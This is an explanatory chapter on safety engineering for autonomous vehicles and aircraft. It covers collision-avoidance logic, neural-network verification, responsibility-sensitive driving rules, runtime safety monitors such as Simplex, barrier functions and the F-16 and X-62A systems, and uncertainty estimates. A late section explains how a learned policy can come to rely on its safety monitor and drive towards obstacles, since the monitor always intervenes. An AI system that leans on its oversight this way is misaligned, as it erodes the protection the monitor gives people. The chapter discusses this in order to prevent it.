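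The main safety measure was the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall. The largest drop in the number of alerts came from encounters where aircraft intentionally passed each other with 500 feet of vertical separation, for which alerts fell by 56%. Reducing these alerts matters because pilots may come to distrust a system that often interrupts safe flying.

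However, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on parallel approaches. Its designers had not modelled that procedure, so the table treated aircraft lining up for neighbouring runways as ordinary converging traffic.

These results probably make ACAS X look slightly better than it is. The team had tuned the logic over six rounds of testing on the same four kinds of data, so the final comparison did not use new encounters. The radar recordings also contained only cases in which TCAS had alerted, so the team could use them to find which of those alerts ACAS X would drop, but not where ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not.

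### Two gigabytes in a small network

ACAS Xu can also advise turns, which makes its table much larger. The state has seven variables: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five actions are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Even after being thinned by a factor of 180, the table held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB. Older certified avionics would need a table smaller than about 120 MB.

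Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced the storage to 2.4 MB. Unlike the braking policy, the network learns by copying a finished solution and never explores. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small copying error can swap them. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues then penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better, and the share rose to 90–94%.

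A single network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table. Julian and colleagues replaced that network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and these ran slightly faster than the table. Charts of the new advisories looked much like the table's, but in 10 million simulated encounters the probability of a near midair collision was 25% higher than with the table. They fixed this by changing the training to remove an abrupt jump in the scores that the networks reproduced badly, and to account for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight.

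The final networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. The difference is about 21 events in 10 million encounters, too few to call the networks safer. The networks reversed their advisories in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table. Still, they did about as well as the table, which was a thousand times larger.

### What a proof about the network covers

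Simulation tests a network at a finite number of points, but the network also produces outputs at every point in between. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to check whole regions at once and applied it to the 45 networks.

Each network has 300 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network is a set of linear equations, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a desired property, using an extension of the simplex method for linear problems. It lets a unit's input and output temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them, and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases only when repeated repairs fail. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds throughout the region.

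| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| "Strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
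| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after "weak left", if vertical separation is large | 1 | False |

Katz and colleagues proved three other properties of single networks. They judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks are deliberately biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. There had already been signs of it in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

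Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate its proofs. The proofs also cover only the network's advisories. Proving that the network always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead does not establish that the turn prevents a collision, which depends on how the aircraft move. Scale is another problem, since checking the first of the distant-intruder properties took more than four days of computing for networks with only five inputs. Later work such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the method to convolutional networks, which often process camera images.

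### Limits instead of probabilities

A car meets many more road users than an aircraft meets other aircraft, and nobody has a reliable table of what all those road users will do next. A neural network can predict their movements, but its probabilities are useful only if they reflect how uncertain those movements really are. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which does not rely on such probabilities. RSS, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defines limits on what other road users can reasonably be expected to do and requires the car to be safe against any behavior within those limits.

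Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims for a car that never causes a crash and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not aim for absolute safety, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent the cars around it from hitting it. Its rules formalise common sense, for example that a driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way.

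The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. In the worst case that RSS considers, the car in front brakes as hard as the limit allows, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately:

d = vᵣρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (vᵣ + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·a_own) − v_f²/(2·a_lead)

vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a_acc is the acceleration during that time, a_own is the minimum braking guaranteed for the rear car, and a_lead is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

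Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2, a_own = 4 and a_lead = 8 m/s². Before it brakes, the rear car covers 10 m plus another 0.25 m because it is accelerating. It then needs 55.1 m to stop from 21 m/s, while the front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m, which is a two-second gap.

Most of this distance comes from the rear car's modest braking. If the car were guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance would shrink to 13 m. The shorter distance is a strong commercial reason to guarantee hard braking, but the car must then be able to brake that hard even with worn tyres on a wet road.

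When the gap falls below the safe distance, the car may continue for the response time but must then brake at a rate of at least a_own until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, if the front car stays within its limit and does not reverse. The car can deal with each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting acceleration limits, so the calculation stays simple in heavy traffic.

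Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) as more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) carried out such a check for driving along a lane, using a computer theorem prover to confirm that the RSS model has no collisions there. As with Reluplex, the proof is about the model, so it applies to a real car only as far as the model's assumptions hold.

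### Past a parked van

A hidden child is a hard case for both approaches. Suppose a car passes a parked van, and a child who runs out would first become visible 10 m ahead. With a response time of 0.5 s and emergency braking of 8 m/s², the car can stop in time from speeds up to 33 km/h. From 40 km/h it would hit the child at 26 km/h, and from 50 km/h at 43 km/h. If the child becomes visible only 5 m ahead, the highest safe speed is 21 km/h, and no speed is safe if the child steps out directly in front of the bumper.

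A probabilistic calculation weighs the delay from slowing down against the chance of a collision. Slowing from 50 to 33 km/h for 30 m takes about one extra second. If a child runs out at that point on one pass in 100,000, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the collision is worse than 100,000 seconds of delay, which is a little over a day. Almost everyone would agree that it is. At one pass in 10 million, the figure is nearly four months, and at some still lower probability it no longer makes sense to slow down. So the right speed depends on a very small probability that is hard to measure for any particular van and must be much larger outside a school than beside a motorway.

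*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) formulates this situation as a POMDP. The hidden state includes whether a pedestrian is there and how close the car has to come before the pedestrian starts to move. A planner that reasons about the probabilities of these hidden states can also choose actions that improve its view, such as steering half a metre away from the van so that the cameras can see further behind it.

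Under RSS, a car passing the van may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run out into its path, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require it to allow for hidden road users only if they behave reasonably. This assumption keeps traffic moving, but it excludes the event that parents worry about. The limits of reasonable behaviour can vary by place, so a regulator could withdraw the assumption near schools.

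More recent planners prepare for the worst case without driving as if it were certain. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) computes where hypothetical vehicles in the hidden area could go, limits the car's speed accordingly, and keeps a fallback trajectory ready. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) tested a similar idea on a simulated hill crest with a stationary vehicle hidden behind it. The new planner slowed down before the crest and stopped in time, while a planner that considered only visible obstacles could not.

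Some learned driving systems lose track of people they have already detected. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case in which another vehicle completely hides a road user. An existing system, SparseDrive, dropped the road user and planned a path across that person's future route. The BeyondSight system kept an estimate of the person's position and left more room. This amounts to maintaining a belief state, but it helps only with people who were visible earlier.

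The NTSB, the US accident investigator, gives preliminary findings on a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) near an elementary school. A nine-year-old got out of a car queued on the other side of the road and crossed quickly from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

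The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports Waymo's account of the collision. Waymo said the car slowed to less than 6 mph before contact, and estimated from its own model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison reflects the car's fast reaction but takes its approach speed as given. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating the earlier decision in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which examines whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time.

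By a rough calculation, the car would probably not have touched the child if it had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. Constant braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here at least 17² − 6² = 253 in mph squared, so a car that started braking below √253, or about 16 mph, would have stopped before the point of contact.

### When the probabilities or the limits are wrong

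ACAS X can make bad decisions if its probabilities are wrong. In the two-step example, suppose that pilots respond more slowly than the designer assumed, so late alerts fail 20% of the time instead of 5%. At a belief of 5%, the expected cost of waiting is then 11.8, compared with 10.5 for an immediate alert, but the system still waits because its table is based on the 5% failure rate. Errors can also make the system too cautious, as the extra alerts on parallel approaches showed. Avoiding terrain is easier in this respect because terrain does not move.

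RSS has the same weakness in the limits it assumes. If the leading car in the 40 m example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the following car can hit it at up to 23 km/h while obeying every rule. Raising a_lead prevents this but lengthens every gap. With no limit on the leading car's braking, the formula treats that car as a stationary obstacle and requires a 65 m gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because balancing safety against traffic flow is a public decision.

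A wrong limit is easier to find than a wrong probability. Anyone can compare a limit of 8 m/s² with brake tests, but a small error in a pilot model is hard to spot among millions of table entries. However, the probabilistic approach lets engineers weigh a rare danger against a common inconvenience, while RSS treats a limit that drivers exceed once a year the same as one they exceed every day. To estimate how many crashes RSS would not prevent, an engineer still needs the probability that a leading car brakes harder than the limit.

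## Can a separate safety monitor stop a learned policy in time?

The RSS distance rule works no matter how a car chooses its speed. A neural network could drive while a short separate program computes the safe distance many times a second and brakes whenever the gap is too small. Such a program is a *safety monitor*, which checks the policy's actions while the machine runs and changes or replaces unsafe ones. Engineers then have to verify the short program rather than the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that engineers need not repeat this verification when the policy changes, which helps a company that retrains its policy often. But they see a monitor as adding to confidence in the policy, not replacing it.

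### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the classic design, the *Simplex architecture*, in a 2001 paper. (It is unrelated to the simplex method that Reluplex extends.) A complex, unverified controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the machine. Decision logic switches to a simpler, verified *backup controller* when the machine gets too close to an unsafe state. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

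Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, on Sha's paper of the same name, illustrate the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can run the fast program first and pass its output to the slow one. If the list is already in order, the slow program confirms this in a single pass. If not, it sorts the list correctly but takes longer. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with a secondary one from the older 747.

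In Sha's model of software reliability, three complex controllers that vote are less reliable than one built with the same total effort, and a much simpler backup is more reliable than either. In the model's simplest form, a program works with probability e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort put into it. With C = 1 and E = 10, that is 90%. If three teams split the same effort, each program works with probability 74%, and the probability that at least two work is only 83%, even if their faults are independent. A backup with a tenth of the complexity reaches 97% with a third of the effort.

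The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the system stays safe only if the backup controller and the decision logic run correctly. The logic also has to switch to the backup early enough. Foo compares switching at the edge of the permitted region to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

### Where the car can still stop

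A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no rule now, including the car's. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the machine can stay in the constraint set forever.

A set of states is *forward invariant* under a controller if a machine that starts in the set stays there for as long as the controller acts. The safe set is the largest set of permitted states that some controller can make forward invariant. Engineers often settle for a smaller forward invariant set that they can compute, so the monitor intervenes earlier than it has to.

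For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe set has a simple formula. The margin is

h = distance − vτ − v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration they provide. The car is safe as long as h is at least zero. At 50 m and 20 m/s (72 km/h), with τ = 0.5 s and braking of 8 m/s², the margin is 50 − 10 − 25 = 15 m. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it is 50 − 10 − 40 = 0, so the car must start to brake at once.

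Now suppose the monitor assumes a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² whatever the weather and intervenes when its calculated margin reaches zero. At 20 m/s, it intervenes 35 m from the obstacle, and the car travels 10 m of that before the brakes act.

| Actual braking | Actual margin at 50 m | Result if the monitor assumes 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 15 m | Stops just in time |
| 7 m/s² | 11 m | Hits the obstacle at 25 km/h |
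| 6 m/s² | 7 m | Hits it at 36 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | 0 m | Hits it at 44 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | −27 m | Hits it at 57 km/h |

If the brakes are one eighth weaker than assumed, the car could still stop with 11 m to spare by braking at 50 m, but it crashes because the monitor waits too long. The program has no error and its proof is valid, but the guarantee holds only if the real friction is at least as high as assumed.

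### Four kinds of monitor

Few machines have a safe set that can be written as a one-line formula. Engineers have four main ways to compute the set's boundary or keep the machine inside it.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set directly. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest forbidden state, negative if x itself is forbidden. The method looks for V(x), the smallest value of g that the machine will encounter from x onwards if it acts as well as possible. A state is safe if V(x) is at least zero. The calculation resembles the dynamic programming behind ACAS X, but it tracks the worst moment instead of adding up costs:

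V(x) ← min[g(x), max over u of V(x′)]

Here u is the action and x′ is the state that follows. For the car and the wall, V starts as the distance to the wall. The first pass marks as unsafe the states from which even full braking leads to a collision in the next step. The second marks the states from which even full braking leads to one of those, and so on until nothing changes. Engineers can include gusts or other disturbances by assuming the worst one at each step.

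The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, a grid over the car's distance and speed has 10,000 entries. A grid for an aircraft model with eight variables has 10¹⁶, which takes about 10,000 terabytes at one byte per entry.

A *control barrier function* is a margin h that comes with a limit on how fast it may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Far from danger, h is large and the limit on how fast it may decrease has little effect. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the machine cannot cross the boundary. At each moment, a small optimisation finds the action closest to the policy's choice among those that satisfy the limit.

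When the car with 8 m/s² brakes decelerates at u, its margin changes at the rate −v + u(τ + v/a). At 20 m/s this is −20 + 3u. With α = 1 per second and a margin of 15 m, the condition is −20 + 3u ≥ −15, so the car must brake at 1.7 m/s² or more. The filter changes nothing if the policy already brakes at 3 m/s², and brakes at 1.7 m/s² if the policy does not brake at all. At the same speed with no margin left, the minimum rises to 6.7 m/s². A Simplex monitor would do nothing until the margin was almost gone and then brake fully. Finding a suitable h is difficult. The formula for the car works because it never requires more than 8 m/s² of braking while the car is in the safe set, but there is no general method for finding such a formula for a machine with limited brakes, thrust or steering.

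*Predictive safety filters* check each action before the machine takes it, so they don't need a description of the whole safe set. The filter predicts the state the action would lead to, then searches for a plan from there to a condition the machine can hold indefinitely, such as standing still at the roadside for a car or flying a holding circle for an aeroplane. If there is such a plan, the policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter searches for the closest action that has one, and if it finds none, it continues with the plan from the previous step. The machine always has a valid plan if it starts with one and the predictions are right.

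Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use checks during operation so that the backup controller doesn't need to be verified. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues note, however, that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and that a computer checks only a finite number of points along the predicted path. At 20 m/s with ten checks a second, these points are 2 m apart, so the filter could miss a narrow post unless it adds a buffer. Waymo's onboard validation layer also checks its robotaxis' planned trajectories.

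A *shield* starts from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". An example is "Always, if the signal is red, do not enter the crossing". Software turns the rule and a simplified model of the world into a game, in which the machine picks an action and the world can then change in any way the model allows. The software repeatedly removes the states from which the machine could be forced to break the rule. This produces a table of permitted actions for each remaining state, which engineers can use during training and operation.

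Suppose a car moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step and can change its speed by one cell per step. From speed 3 it needs 2 + 1 = 3 free cells to stop. It may therefore stay at speed 3 for another step only if there are at least six free cells before a red signal. With three to five, it has to slow down. Shields can also express rules about order and timing that a single margin cannot, such as giving way to whoever arrived first. But the table is only as accurate as its division of the road into cells, since a real car moves continuously.

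### Automatic pull-ups in the F-16

The strongest evidence from regular service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on its F-16s in 2014. It supervises human pilots, who can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground if they lose consciousness or become disoriented. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers.

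*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by Skoog, the project's NASA manager, describes how the system works. The system is in effect a predictive filter with a single fixed plan. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, scans the ground ahead and keeps the highest point in each band of distance. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. When this path touches the terrain profile, including an allowance for errors, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

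The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a system that pulled up at the wrong moment could cause a crash, and pilots would switch off one that kept interrupting them.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight-test programme run to find out how late a recovery has to start for pilots to accept it. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. They accepted a recovery that was both aggressive, meaning it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and timely, meaning it started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when an aggressive recovery would still clear the ground.

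The combined errors in the map, navigation and prediction must also fit within those 1.5 seconds, or the system will either annoy the pilot or act too late. Measuring the margin in time works better than measuring it in height because time accounts for speed and dive angle. For example, an aircraft descending at 900 feet per second loses 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 100 feet per second loses only 150. A monitor for a learned policy could intervene earlier because a neural network has no comfort threshold, but this would hinder the mission somewhat.

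In the test flights, the crew started with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time and worked down to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure by the end of testing in 2010.

In May 2016, for example, Auto GCAS saved an in-service F-16 and its student pilot over Arizona. The pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio three times. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A warning alone would not have helped because the pilot was unconscious.

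By December 2026, Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The definition of a save is not always clear. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents in the F-22, a stealth fighter with a different version of the software. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft.

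Even an undisputed number of saves does not give a success rate, because that also requires the number of dives the system failed to stop. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar figure as a design target for historical accidents. Still, saving a dozen aircraft that would probably have hit the ground is much better evidence than a simulation.

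A newer design, from Altunkaya and Özkol's *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), replaces the trajectory prediction with a control barrier function. The paper defines a recovery as nuisance-free only if the aircraft's closest approach to the ground exactly matches the chosen buffer and at least one control stays at its limit until then. In simulation, the system recovered an F-16 from 849 of 850 random dives. A second filter checks its commands so that the recovery does not stall or overload the aircraft.

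### Guardrails on the X-62A

Auto GCAS takes over completely for a few seconds, which suits an emergency but not an aircraft that has to work close to a limit for a long time. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues developed Guardrails, which takes control gradually. They flew it at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, published in March 2026, reports the results and describes this as the first use of a control strategy with barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that sells safety technology for robots.

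A human piloted the aircraft in these tests, so Guardrails did not supervise a learned policy. Its designers also intend it for AI pilots, and the X-62A has flown under learned control on other occasions.

The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right depending on which is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a *geofence*, a boundary around forbidden airspace. Guardrails continually simulates this turn from the current state. The margin h is either the smallest clearance from any limit during the simulated turn or a measure of whether the turn reaches its goal, whichever is smaller. The simulation must extend a long way ahead because the turn is wide. At 200 m/s with a 60-degree bank, for example, the turn has a radius of 2.4 km, and an aircraft heading straight for the fence would fly that far towards it before turning parallel.

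Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with that of the backup:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

where h is at least zero and β sets how sharply control shifts. If βh is 3, the backup has 5% of the control. If βh is 0.7, it has half, and if the margin is zero, it has all of it. Singletary and colleagues proved that this rule keeps the modelled aircraft in the safe set, because the command approaches the backup's at the boundary. The rule needs no optimisation and no derivatives of h, which would be costly to compute for an aircraft.

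The team flew 14 test points on five flights, and the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

In the load test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g. Guardrails capped the command to keep it within the limits, but the measured load still exceeded them by fractions of a g. The model treated the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, but the real aircraft overshot. Adding a small buffer to the cap, or using a better model, would remove the excess.

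In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ remained below 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ quickly fell towards zero. But near the limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The team could have reduced this by giving the backup more control near the limits, but it wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

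The geofence test began with the aircraft flying straight at the fence. Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side, but the aircraft held its course, with λ close to 1.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, Guardrails put the aircraft into a 75-degree bank beside the fence. The pilot later turned hard towards the fence again with the nose down, and the aircraft reached the fence and the altitude floor at about the same time. Guardrails kept it from crossing either and limited the commanded load to 4 g. In the longest test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the same three limits for ten minutes.

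Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, which is accurate for the altitude and geofence limits but generous for the load limit. The flights show that a real aircraft can follow the blending rule and that an eight-variable model can be good enough for these limits. They provide less evidence about how the monitor would perform over thousands of flights, instead of five, with a neural network, which could give commands that no pilot would think of. The safety proof places only mild conditions on the source of the commands, so a learned policy would not automatically invalidate it, but such a policy would test the model in more unusual states.

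### Wrong models and wrong sensors

The load overshoots and the wet-road problem both arise because the monitor's model differs from the machine. The usual fix is to make the safe set *robust*, so that it stays invariant for every parameter value in a plausible range. If the available braking deceleration could be anywhere from 5 to 8 m/s², the monitor assumes 5. This works, but at 20 m/s the car then brakes 15 m earlier than it needs to on a dry road. Data from the road could later justify a larger safe set.

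A robust range helps only with the effects an engineer has included. The Guardrails model did not include changes in airspeed, and some tests involved rapid losses of speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest additional limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent such losses.

The monitor also needs to measure the state correctly. At 20 m/s, a speed reading that is 1 m/s too low makes the braking margin look about 3 m larger than it is. Engineers can subtract a known measurement error from the margin, but this does not help if the perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, because the monitor then has no distance to that pedestrian to use in the calculation.

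Auto GCAS disables itself if it cannot confirm that its sensors are reliable. The FAA VAIL project gives the example of an unverified orientation reading, which might cause the system to steer the aircraft into the ground. Disabling the system makes sense when a capable pilot is on board. A driverless car has no pilot to take over, so if its monitor switched off whenever a sensor failed, the car would lose protection when it needed it most.

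Copies of the same network are of little use for checking perception because they tend to make the same mistakes. Different algorithms or sensors share fewer mistakes, so they make better checks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and lets the learned and safety components cooperate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that perception software should report "unknown" when it cannot identify something, together with its uncertainty. A monitor could then slow the car down instead of treating a doubtful detection as a clear road.

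### Too many interventions, and limits that clash

A monitor can prevent nearly every collision and still intervene too often to be usable. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated a NASA system for light aircraft, separate from the one in the F-16. The system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where aircraft often approach the ground on purpose. The system needs further tuning, and simulated rescues alone are a poor test because they don't measure unnecessary interventions.

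Safety limits can also conflict with each other. The 75-degree bank in the Guardrails test came close to causing such a conflict. A level turn at a bank angle φ requires a load of 1/cos φ, which is 3.9 g at 75 degrees. At 76 degrees it would be 4.1 g, so the aircraft could not hold its altitude without exceeding the 4 g limit. A car has the same problem when it must brake for a child but a lorry is following closely.

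Separate monitors for each limit do not solve this, because each limit may have a safe manoeuvre even when no single manoeuvre satisfies them all. For example, one monitor might find that the car can avoid the child by steering left, while another finds that it can avoid an oncoming van by steering right. Guardrails combines all its limits into a single margin and checks that one backup turn satisfies them together. A turn that passes this check is safe, but if it fails, some other manoeuvre might still be safe, so a monitor with only one backup intervenes more often than it needs to. The designer also has to decide in advance which limit the car should violate if it reaches a state with no safe option.

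### When the policy leans on the monitor

Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much may fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. A learned policy can develop a similar habit. If the monitor corrects every dangerous action during training, the policy never crashes, so training gives it no incentive to avoid the safety boundary. It may learn to drive at full speed towards every obstacle because the monitor always brakes.

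If a learned policy comes to rely on the safety monitor, most of the benefit of having two layers can be lost. Suppose a policy on its own would hit an obstacle on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor fails on one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a collision happens on one approach in 10 million. But if the policy relies on the monitor on every approach, the rate is one in 10,000, a thousand times higher. It is also doubtful that the failures are independent, because a wet road can cause both the policy and the monitor to fail.

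The simplest remedy is to subtract some reward whenever the monitor intervenes, which encourages the policy to stay away from the boundary. As with any fixed penalty, too large a value makes the policy overly cautious. Engineers can also test the finished policy in a simulator with the monitor switched off to see how often it crashes. A policy that does badly in that test might still be acceptable if the monitor never fails, but then the monitor alone has to meet the safety target for the whole vehicle.

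## How can a machine tell that it is outside what it has learned?

The braking policy's training included no pedestrians crossing at an ordinary walking pace, and its output would not show this gap. A safety monitor could slow the car in such cases if it had an estimate of the policy's model uncertainty. Engineers can base that estimate on how far the situation is from the training data, how much several models disagree, or how large the model's past errors were.

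### A margin that widens away from the data

A *Gaussian process* predicts a quantity together with a standard deviation, on the assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs. Suppose an engineer wants to know how hard a car can brake at different road temperatures. Before any test, the engineer assumes a deceleration of m = 7 m/s² with a standard deviation of s = 1 m/s². One test stop at 20 °C then gives y = 8 m/s², with measurement noise of σ = 0.2 m/s². At any temperature x, the prediction and its variance are

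mean = m + k·(y − m)/(s² + σ²)

variance = s² − k²/(s² + σ²)

where k = s²·exp(−(x − 20)²/(2ℓ²)) measures how closely the deceleration at x is related to the one at 20 °C. The length ℓ, here 10 °C, sets how quickly that relation fades. With more test stops, the formulas keep the same form, with matrices in place of single numbers.

| Road temperature | Predicted deceleration (m/s²) | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations below |
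|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 7.96 | 0.20 | 7.6 |
| 10 °C | 7.58 | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| 0 °C | 7.13 | 0.99 | 5.1 |
| −10 °C | 7.01 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

If a monitor used the last column as its braking assumption, the car would leave more room on cold roads even though it has no data on them. Safe exploration methods use similar bounds to decide what to try next.

But at −10 °C the road may be icy, and the real deceleration may be 1 m/s², six standard deviations below the prediction. The standard deviation cannot exceed the initial 1 m/s², however much the conditions differ from those in the data. A surprising measurement does not widen it either, because y does not appear in the formula for the variance. The margin is therefore reliable only if the engineer has chosen s and ℓ well. Exact Gaussian processes also become slow with large data sets, since ten times as many measurements take about a thousand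 times as much computing, so they are better suited to modeling brakes than to processing camera images.

### Networks that disagree

For neural networks, the usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks end up with similar predictions where data are plentiful, but tend to disagree where data are thin because little constrains them there.

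Suppose five networks predict how far a pedestrian will move in two seconds, each with its own standard deviation of 0.5 m. For an ordinary walker, they predict 2.7, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.9 m. For someone on an electric scooter, they predict 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 m. The total variance is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their predictions. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) treats the first part as chance variation and the second as model uncertainty. Chance variation is 0.25 m² in both cases, but model uncertainty rises from 0.004 m² for the walker to 2 m² for the scooter rider. The total standard deviation triples, from 0.5 to 1.5 m.

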